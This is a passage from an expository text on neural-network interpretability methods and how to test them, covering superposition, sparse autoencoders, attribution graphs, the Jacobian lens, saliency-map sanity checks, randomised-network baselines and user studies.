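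On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. A separate classifier correctly predicted whether the network should add or subtract 93% of the time on expressions of this length. The match was poor, though, for expressions with most of their nesting on the right, such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))), and the predicted totals changed gradually where the real ones jump. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU follows the cumulative strategy only roughly. They analysed the best of 20 trained GRUs, so the others may work differently.

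The two strategies store some of the same numbers, as in the first and last columns of the table, so the correlation of 0.52 doesn't mean that the network partly uses the recursive strategy. A diagnostic classifier can also find information that the network never uses. The unit that followed the operation but barely affected the output could have helped a classifier a great deal. Testing whether the network uses the stored total would require changing it and seeing whether the answer changed to match. A poor prediction doesn't show that the information is absent, since a weighted sum can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

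### Three features in two units

One reason why single units are hard to read is that a network may represent more features than it has units. A feature here is anything in the input that the network represents, such as a topic or a grammatical tense. Suppose two units have to represent three topics. The network can assign each topic a direction on the plane, with angles of 120 degrees between them:

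| Topic | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 responds to all three topics, so no single topic describes it. But the next layer can still distinguish the topics. For a text about cooking, it multiplies the activations (−0.5, 0.87) by each topic's row and adds up the products. This gives 1 for cooking and −0.5 each for sport and law, and a ReLU then sets the negative values to 0.

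This only works if the topics rarely occur together. A text about both sport and cooking has activations of (0.5, 0.87), and the same calculation gives each topic 0.5 instead of 1. A text about all three topics has activations of (0, 0), the same as a text about none of them.

Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Hundreds of units, instead of two, leave room for very many directions that interfere with each other only slightly.

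Superposition also makes a unit's apparent meaning depend on the text used to study it. The texts with the lowest values on unit 1 would all be about cooking in a collection of recipes and sports reports, but all about law in a collection of court judgments and sports reports.

### One unit on four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a similar effect in a real language model. BERT is a transformer that Google researchers introduced in 2018, and the version in this study represents each sentence with 768 numbers in its final layer. They passed 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each collection with the highest activation for a given unit. For unit 221, the results included:

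| Collection | Sentences with the highest activation |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | Historical events, with a date at the start |
| Novels | A character taking out an object, such as a business card |

Someone who had used only one of these collections would have confidently misinterpreted the unit. Across the four collections, the units had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

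The researchers judged the sets of ten sentences without knowing which were random. Two people looked at each set, and these are the shares in which both found a pattern:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activation on a unit | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

The second row is the most important. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 units, so there is no reason to expect it to mean anything, yet it looked as meaningful as a real unit. A clear pattern in a unit's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the unit represents that pattern.

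Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, the collections are in different regions of the model's representation space, so the furthest sentences in any direction come from a different region for each collection. Second, BERT places similar sentences near each other. If one question about a song is far out in some direction, its neighbours are too, and they are also about songs. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

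Some directions did have a more general meaning. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by a unit's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. For 1.9% of the pairs of units and words, the count rose or fell steadily in all four collections. With randomly ordered groups, this would happen 1.7% of the time in a single collection, and almost never in all four if the collections were independent. This method works better than reading the top ten because it uses the whole range of activations.

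They recommend studying a unit on several datasets. This advice also applies to the negation dimensions that Li and colleagues found using a few phrases. It matters less for Karpathy and colleagues' quotation cell, because a quotation mark means much the same thing in any passage and anyone can check the pattern letter by letter.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the features are directions and not units, the next step is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a large number of a model's activations. For a list of activations x, it computes the features f and then tries to rebuild x from them:

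f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here Wₑ and W_d are matrices of weights and bₑ and b_d are biases. There are usually many more features than there are numbers in x. Training minimises:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term makes the copy accurate. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each list of activations from only a few. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training often fixes the length of these columns at 1, since it could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the features tiny and the columns very long.

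For the two units above, the ideal autoencoder has three features, one per topic. The activations (−0.5, 0.87) of a text about cooking then become (0, 1, 0), which is easier to read. However, the penalty also makes features weaker than they should be. If the cooking feature has value f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the feature's value is 0.9 and the copy is 10% too small. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy worse, so the researcher has to choose the balance.

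A person or another language model usually names a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The same procedure misled people about unit 221, so an autoencoder's features also need checking on several collections, even though the autoencoder might find better directions than a random choice would.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. They scored interpretability automatically by having a language model describe each feature from examples and then use the description to predict where the feature is active. Features from the random transformers scored about as well as those from trained ones.

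The pattern may come from the input, as with the digit clusters in Rauber and colleagues' untrained network. If "hate" always produces roughly the same activations, an autoencoder can find a "hate" feature even in a transformer with random weights, and the feature's description will be accurate. A good score therefore shows that a feature is easy to describe, but doesn't show that the model learned it.

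### Drawing the path to an answer

Even a correct list of features doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. An attribution graph tries to show this for a single prompt. Researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from features like those of a sparse autoencoder. They run the prompt and hold fixed how much each attention head draws from each earlier word. They then draw the words, the active features and the likely outputs as points joined by lines. The strength of the line from feature s to feature t is:

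Contribution = activation of s × weight from s to t

If s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.5, s contributes 1 to the sum that reaches t. If s is inactive in a prompt, the line from s to t disappears. By contrast, Tzeng and Ma's products of weights were the same for every voxel.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic drew a graph for a prompt asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce the model's answer, "Austin". A direct path also connects "Dallas" to "Austin". To check the graph, the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

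The test supports the main path, because an answer that came only from the direct link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't have changed to the capital of California. But the graph doesn't show why the attention heads moved information from one word to another, since the method holds their attention patterns fixed. The substitute is also imperfect, so each graph includes "error" points that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

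### Which words an activation could lead to

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) avoids the naming problem by linking directions to words in the model's vocabulary from the start. Its method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), measures how a small change in one layer's activations affects what the model may write, immediately or later in the text.

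Let h be the activations in the residual stream at some layer and word position t. The method calculates the derivatives of the final layer's activations at that position and every later position t′, then averages them over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₜ

To read a particular list of activations, the J-lens multiplies it by J and converts the result into a score for every word, using the model's own final step:

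Lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for words, and norm is its usual rescaling. An older method, the logit lens, applies this final step directly to h, which works well in late layers but less well in earlier ones.

Li and colleagues also used derivatives, but for one sentence at a time. Averaging over many prompts matters because a direction can have different effects in different prompts. A "spider" direction might make "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "silk" more likely in a question about webs. Averaging dilutes these effects but preserves the direction's general tendency to make the word "spider" more likely.

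One of the prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8" without writing "spider", but "spider" appeared in the J-lens at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "6". For example, if the strengths were 3 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant", the swap would change them to 0.2 and 3.

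In a test with 50 such questions, the exchange produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the animals had its effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal first. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8".

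Researchers disagree about how much such interventions prove. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing activations along chosen directions can create an illusion of understanding. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) answered that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition, and attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their method. That dispute was about directions learned by a different procedure from the J-lens, whose directions come from an average over general text and were not fitted to the spider question.

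### Small parts with large effects

J-space is the part of the activations that a few J-lens directions can account for. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once, and they explain at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder features point in directions similar to the J-lens directions. Most of the others relate to grammar and other low-level details.

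This small part has a large effect on the answers. For 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the researchers found a direction for that step without using the J-lens and split it into two parts. The part inside the J-space accounted for roughly 10–15% of the direction's variation:

| What they exchanged | Answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The rest | 28% |
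| The rest, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

These figures are a warning about PCA and t-SNE plots, which could show mostly information that has little to do with the answer.

A word can appear in the J-lens without affecting how the model performs a task. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whatever the model had to do next. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when the researchers asked for the language, or for a famous author who wrote in it. But after the swap, the model could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish and detect a French sentence inserted into it. The results were similar across eight passages.

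Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the "global workspace" in neuroscience, through which the brain is thought to make a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) relates this to the thoughts people can describe and control. The paper takes no position on whether language models have subjective experiences, and the experiments don't depend on the comparison.

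The J-lens has directions only for concepts that are a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Those layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the method may fail there. The main experiments all use Anthropic's own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open one.

Another experiment examines how a model tracks line length, which Karpathy and colleagues' cell also seemed to do. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the J-lens and the model answered "46". Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65".

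When asked to continue the passage instead, the model broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens and the exchange made no difference. The model must have had some measure of the line's length that the J-lens did not show.

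## Testing whether a picture is true to the network and useful to people

The J-lens missed a line length that the model was using. A picture can also show something that the network never learned. Looking at the picture more closely won't reveal either problem, so researchers have developed tests that don't depend on how convincing it looks.

### Maps of a network with random weights

An edge detector is a simple program that outlines the shapes in an image without using a neural network, yet its output can look very much like a saliency map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting with the top layer and working down, and redrew the maps at each stage. A map that stays the same throughout can't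 be showing anything the network learned in training.

They also trained networks on the same images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new images. If a map looks the same for one of these networks as for a network trained on the correct labels, the map doesn't explain how the images relate to their labels.

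| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | Takes the derivative of the class score for each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Uses derivatives at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative derivatives to 0 on the way back through each ReLU | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the two previous maps together | Failed |
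| Derivatives × input, integrated gradients | Multiply derivatives by the pixel values, or by their distance from a baseline | Mixed |

The multiplication explains the mixed results. Suppose an image has two black pixels with a value of 0 and two bright ones with values of 0.9 and 1. If the trained network's derivatives for the bright pixels are 0.8 and −0.6, the map's values are 0, 0, 0.72 and −0.6. If the randomised network's derivatives are −0.5 and 0.9, the values are 0, 0, −0.45 and 0.9. The signs for the bright pixels have reversed, but a picture that shows only the sizes would highlight the same two pixels both times, because black pixels always get 0.

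Adebayo and colleagues saw the same thing in photographs. A bird's shape was still visible in the integrated-gradients map after they randomised several blocks of layers. But the rank correlation between the signed maps, which compares the order of the pixels' scores, had fallen to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

Li and colleagues' saliency scores are the sizes of plain derivatives, which passed the test. However, passing only means that a map depends on the weights. A map can depend on the weights and still be misleading, as the recurrent network's map was when it gave "hate" almost no saliency.

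### Disputes over the randomisation test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the result depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit. Even a randomised network may respond mainly to the digit, and a correct map of the trained network should highlight the digit too. Similar maps from the two networks are then no evidence against the method.

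Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from the randomised network's. In one, some images contained a rectangle or a circle as well as a digit. One network learned to identify the digit and another the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each image combined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted the right object in both tasks. However, Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against.

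Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the randomisation test with erasure. They blurred parts of an image and measured how well each map predicted the change in the output. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat plain derivatives and integrated gradients, although both had done worse than plain derivatives on the randomisation test. LRP passes the output score back through the network, dividing each unit's share, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs add 3 and 1 to a unit's sum, they get three quarters and one quarter of its relevance.

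Binder and colleagues found two reasons for the disagreement. The first is that noisy maps do too well on the test. The test often measures similarity with SSIM, an index that compares two images patch by patch. If two patches have the same average and variance, SSIM is roughly their correlation. Two maps with some structure in common might score 0.6, while two patches of random noise score about 0. Since a low score counts as a pass, a method that drew only noise would do extremely well.

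The second reason is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In one such network, the class scores after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated with the scores before, so an accurate map should also have stayed similar.

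The result of the randomisation test can depend on the choice of similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on an image classifier with a built-in map, the map after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, suggesting almost no change. But the tenths of the image that the two maps marked as most important overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the randomisation test, but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings.

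Small changes can also make a failing method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) calculates derivatives for all the labels instead of only the chosen one, and makes the labels compete for each pixel. With this change, derivatives × input and LRP both passed the sanity checks.

The most relevant follow-up for language models is Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues' *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and then randomised it layer by layer. In an image classifier, integrated gradients had kept the outline of the image after randomisation, but on text the scores soon bore no resemblance to the originals. An embedding has no visible outline, and the method sums the scores across its dimensions to get one score per word, so much of the input's pattern cancels out. The failures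 on images therefore don't automatically apply to pictures of text.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. A map that doesn't change under any randomisation is useless for explaining what a network learned, but given Binder and colleagues' results, a map that changes less than another isn't necessarily worse.

### The dead salmon

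In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many points without accounting for chance matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a neural network. It passes 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averages the activations over each sentence. It then applies PCA to these averages at each layer and tests whether a sentence's position along each direction correlates with its sentiment. Some correlations have a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no relationship.

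With 12 layers and 50 directions in each, 30 of the 600 correlations would be expected to pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold, such as 0.05 divided by 600. The paper deliberately omits this correction, and the correlations aren't expected to survive it. This part of the demonstration is a warning about careless analysis and offers little evidence about careful work.

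The paper's other result, which is harder to dismiss, is that a probe (a diagnostic classifier like the ones Hupkes and colleagues used) could predict the sentiment from the random network's activations better than chance. As with Heap and colleagues' random transformers, this is probably because different words produce different activations whatever the weights are, so the probe can learn which activations go with which label.

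### Comparing a network with randomised copies

The paper's solution is to run the same analysis on many randomised networks and compare their scores with the trained network's. If B is the number of randomised networks and m is how many of them match or beat the trained one, then:

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

One way to test the negation dimensions in Li and colleagues' heatmaps is to score a network by how many dimensions always move the same way when "not" is added to a phrase. A researcher would compute this score for the trained network and for 99 randomised ones. If 3 of the 99 score at least as high as the trained network, p = (1 + 3) / (99 + 1) = 0.04.

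Adding 1 to both numbers counts the trained network as one of the group. A trained network that beats all 99 randomised networks then gets a p-value of 0.01 rather than 0, which 99 comparisons can't justify. Getting below 0.05 takes at least 20 randomised networks, since 1/21 is 0.048.

Both the p-value and the size of the difference are necessary, because the p-value can be low even when the difference is small. If randomised networks always have 8 or 9 such dimensions and the trained one has 10, p is 0.01, but training has added only one or two dimensions.

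*Dead Salmons* uses the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised networks each:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Accuracy is highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
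| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Even the embeddings are much better | The final layers are clearly better |

The first row shows that a probe doing better than guessing, a result researchers often report, is weak evidence that the network computed the sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the test used only 1,000 sentences and averaged the activations over each one, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

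In the third row, the randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, which already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to 38%, while trained layers gradually raised it. Unlike full randomisation, this control separates what the later layers add from what the embeddings already contain. Shuffled labels and partly trained networks test other things, so researchers need to say which control they chose.

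### When several explanations fit equally well

The paper's more ambitious claim is that even a perfect test against randomised networks wouldn't identify a single explanation. In its example network, two units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers often test an explanation by erasing every unit it leaves out and checking whether the output stays the same. By this test, it is a perfect explanation to say that A alone produces the output, that B alone does, or that both do.

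Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple. Changing one unit at a time does. In this table, the input is 0:

| | Output when A is set to 1 | Output when B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The real network | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction if only A matters | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction if only B matters | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction if both matter | 1 | 1 |

Only the last explanation gets both columns right. The right changes were easy to find here because the example has two units and we know where to look. The paper acknowledges that finding them in a large network is an unsolved problem. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" in the J-lens experiments is a change of this kind. The new answer is good evidence that the "spider" direction matters, but it doesn't rule out a second path that would also have produced the original answer.

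*Dead Salmons* also responds to several objections, including that these problems belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper replies that most of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on the power of probes, are statistical remedies anyway. This is fair, but it is also a sizeable concession to the objection, because a method that reliably passed such controls would be a better method.

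Another objection is that a network carries out one particular algorithm, so there must be one true explanation. The paper answers that the evidence still has to distinguish this explanation from its rivals, and the example with A and B shows how it can fail to. This seems right whether or not one believes in a single true explanation.

A more practical objection is that an explanation only has to be useful. The paper argues that testing usefulness without a control can also produce spurious results like the dead salmon's. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. This exemption could reasonably cover Karpathy and colleagues' coloured texts if readers treat the quotation cell as a hypothesis.

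### Documents with a known answer

Researchers can use randomised networks to test whether a picture depends on training, but not whether it highlights the right words. For that, they need texts in which they know where the evidence is. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) creates such texts by mixing sentences from different documents.

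Each hybrid document has ten sentences, taken from newsgroup posts on 20 topics or from positive and negative Yelp reviews. If the network classifies a hybrid as being about electronics, the most important word should come from an electronics post. A method scores a hit if the word it ranks highest comes from such a post.

The second test uses grammar. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the verb is singular because "link" is singular. A network reads the words before the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. If the prediction is right, the subject should be the highest-ranked word.

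These are some of the hit rates for LSTMs:

| Method | Yelp | Newsgroups | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the derivatives | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Derivatives × embedding | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Replacing one word with zeros | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Replacing seven words at a time | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
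| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | 0.66 |

The method in the first row is the closest to the saliency maps of Li and colleagues. On Yelp reviews, which are also a sentiment task, it did slightly worse than choosing a word at random. On newsgroups it was barely better than random. It was worse at finding a verb's subject than always choosing the last word before the verb. These results cast further doubt on the claim, based on such maps, that LSTMs have a sharper focus.

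However, the test is a little unfair to this method, which ignores the direction of a word's effect. A word from a negative review may influence a positive classification by lowering its score, but the test counts it as a miss. The method also did much better on a convolutional network, with a hit rate of 0.79 on newsgroups.

Erasure did well, but the best number of words to erase depended on the task. Erasing seven words at once helps when several words in a post each indicate its topic, but makes it harder to tell a verb's subject from the words next to it.

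The known answers aren't perfect. A positive review can contain a negative sentence. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" isn't a noun, but it is a good clue that the verb is plural. Poerner and colleagues think the scores are still good enough for comparing methods.

They didn't ask people which words matter because people may not pick the words the network uses. In the newsgroup data, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so the network probably learned to use it as a clue. One of the methods highlighted the name, but a human annotator had not marked it as relevant. By the annotator's choices, the method was wrong, although it may have correctly shown what the network used.

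### Plausible scores and consistent scores

*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) extended the grammar test to larger language models and added a second kind of test. The first test checks whether the scores are plausible. After "the consultant that loves the parents", the verb should be singular, so "consultant" should get a higher score than "parents". If the model wrongly predicts a plural verb, "parents" should get the higher score. Ding and Koehn ran a similar test on the gender of pronouns.

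A model's choice of verb also depends on meaning. After "At the polling station people", the word "vote" is likely because of "polling station" as well as "people". To isolate the grammar, Ding and Koehn replaced each model's last layer with a probe that predicts only number or gender.

They compared derivatives × input with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over 30 copies of the input with a little noise added. The table shows how often each method passed, where guessing would pass about half the time:

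| Method | LSTM, number | Transformer, number | LSTM, gender | Transformer, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives × input | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The number columns use newspaper text and the gender columns use artificial sentences. Plain derivatives again did poorly on the LSTM. Ding and Koehn also tried the size of the derivatives, as Li and colleagues did, and found that it did much worse than multiplying the derivatives by the input.

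The second test checks whether the scores stay consistent when the model's reasoning should not change. One version swaps words, for example changing "The nun bought the son a gift because" to "The woman bought the boy a gift because". The other compares the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it. In both, Ding and Koehn measured the correlation between the two sets of scores.

On the LSTM, SmoothGrad's results on the two tests differed widely. It passed the plausibility test on gender 98% of the time, but when the model predicted a feminine pronoun, the correlation was only 0.56 after swapping words and 0.07 between the large and small models. On the transformer, these correlations were 0.78 and 0.66.

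A low correlation between two models doesn't necessarily mean the method is flawed, because the smaller model could reach the same answers in a different way. A high correlation isn't enough to show that the method works, since a method that always highlighted the second word would be perfectly consistent and explain nothing. Adebayo and colleagues' test would catch this, because the scores wouldn't change when the weights were randomised. The two tests therefore complement each other, since scores should change when the computation changes and not otherwise.

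*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the importance scores of 116 sparse autoencoder features with the measured effects of steering, which means changing a feature's strength. For SHAP and integrated gradients, the correlation between score and effect was about 0.26 to 0.28. If scores and effects were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.26 would rank two features correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores didn't significantly predict the direction of the effect.

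*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the fault lies partly in how people train models. It defines a score as faithful if the score predicts the effect of an intervention and the model saw that kind of intervention during training. According to the paper, derivatives fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes, while people care about larger ones, and erasure fails the second because most models never train on erased inputs. Training a model on texts with masked words makes it possible to satisfy both conditions. This avoids the problem of unnatural inputs, but it doesn't help with a network already trained in the ordinary way.

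### Whether people understand more

A picture can be accurate but useless to the person looking at it. Neither Tzeng and Ma nor Li and colleagues report a user study. Their examples show what the researchers noticed after building the tools themselves and with knowledge of the networks.

The most informative studies give people a task with a right answer, because a picture can look helpful and still leave people with the wrong answer. Poerner and colleagues mention two such studies. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) compared how well different versions of their method, LIME, helped non-experts remove misleading words from a classifier's training data. Selvaraju and colleagues (2017), who introduced GradCAM, tested whether explanations helped non-experts tell which of two image classifiers was more accurate.

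Many studies ask people for their opinions instead. Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026), in *NeuroViz*, present a web tool that animates the training of a small network. Green pulses travel forwards with the activations, red pulses travel backwards with the errors, and each weight changes when the red pulse arrives. They asked 31 graduate students to try it alongside six other tools, for five to seven minutes each and in random order. The students then filled in a questionnaire:

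| | NeuroViz | TensorFlow Playground | Netron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (0–100) | 80.97 | 77.82 | 59.76 |
| Mental workload (1–5, lower is better) | 1.68 | 1.75 | 2.38 |
| Trust (1–5) | 4.20 | 3.93 | 3.63 |

NeuroViz had the best average on all three measures. Its usability score was significantly higher than those of four tools, but TensorFlow Playground, which also animates the training of small networks, wasn't one of them. Netron displays a network's structure but not its training, so its low score is weak evidence about the quality of NeuroViz's animation.

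None of this measures understanding, because the students had no fixed tasks and nobody checked whether they could explain how a weight changes or predict what a network would do. More than 70% said the visualisations had substantially increased their sense of how transparent training is, but they could have felt the same after watching a misleading animation. All of them had also studied neural networks already, although Sharma and Rawassizadeh describe newcomers as the people who struggle most with training.

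Trust is a particularly risky measure of success, because a good picture of a bad network should make people trust the network less. People are also easily satisfied. In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found patterns along random directions as often as they did for real units.

A better study would ask people to predict whether a network will classify sentences as positive or negative. One group would see the real saliency maps and another would see maps from a randomised network. Many of the sentences would have to be ones the network gets wrong, since people can guess without a map that it will call "I hate the movie" negative. If the real maps raised the share of correct predictions from 60% to 70%, the study would need about 360 independent predictions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Predictions from the same person aren't fully independent,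 so a study that collected several from each person would need somewhat more.

An experimenter could test Tzeng and Ma's tool by planting a fault, leaving the top of the head out of the training data. Half the participants would use the parallel-coordinates plot and the other half a plain table of results, and the experimenter would count how many in each group find the gap. Including some networks trained on complete data would also show how many people report a gap that isn't there.

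### Judging a published picture

*Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers state what they are explaining, how certain they are and which alternatives remain. Readers can check a picture in much the same way:

1. Put the claim into one sentence. "The network uses this word", "this word is linked to the right answer" and "information about this word is present in the layer" need different evidence.
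2. Find the formula and try it on a network small enough to work out by hand. For Tzeng and Ma's scores, this reveals the question of whether to multiply or divide by the mean.
3. Find out how many units, inputs or plots the researchers looked at before choosing this one, and whether the pattern holds on data they didn't use to find it.
4. Look for the same picture of randomised networks, preferably at least 20 of them. For a t-SNE plot, also look for a check in the original space, since the plot can create false clusters.
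5. Look for a test with a known answer, and compare the result with an easy alternative such as picking a random word or the last one.
6. Check whether anyone changed the highlighted word or unit and got the predicted effect. Then think of another explanation that would predict the same effect.
7. If the researchers say that the picture helps people, look for a score on a task. Ratings of clarity or trust don't count.
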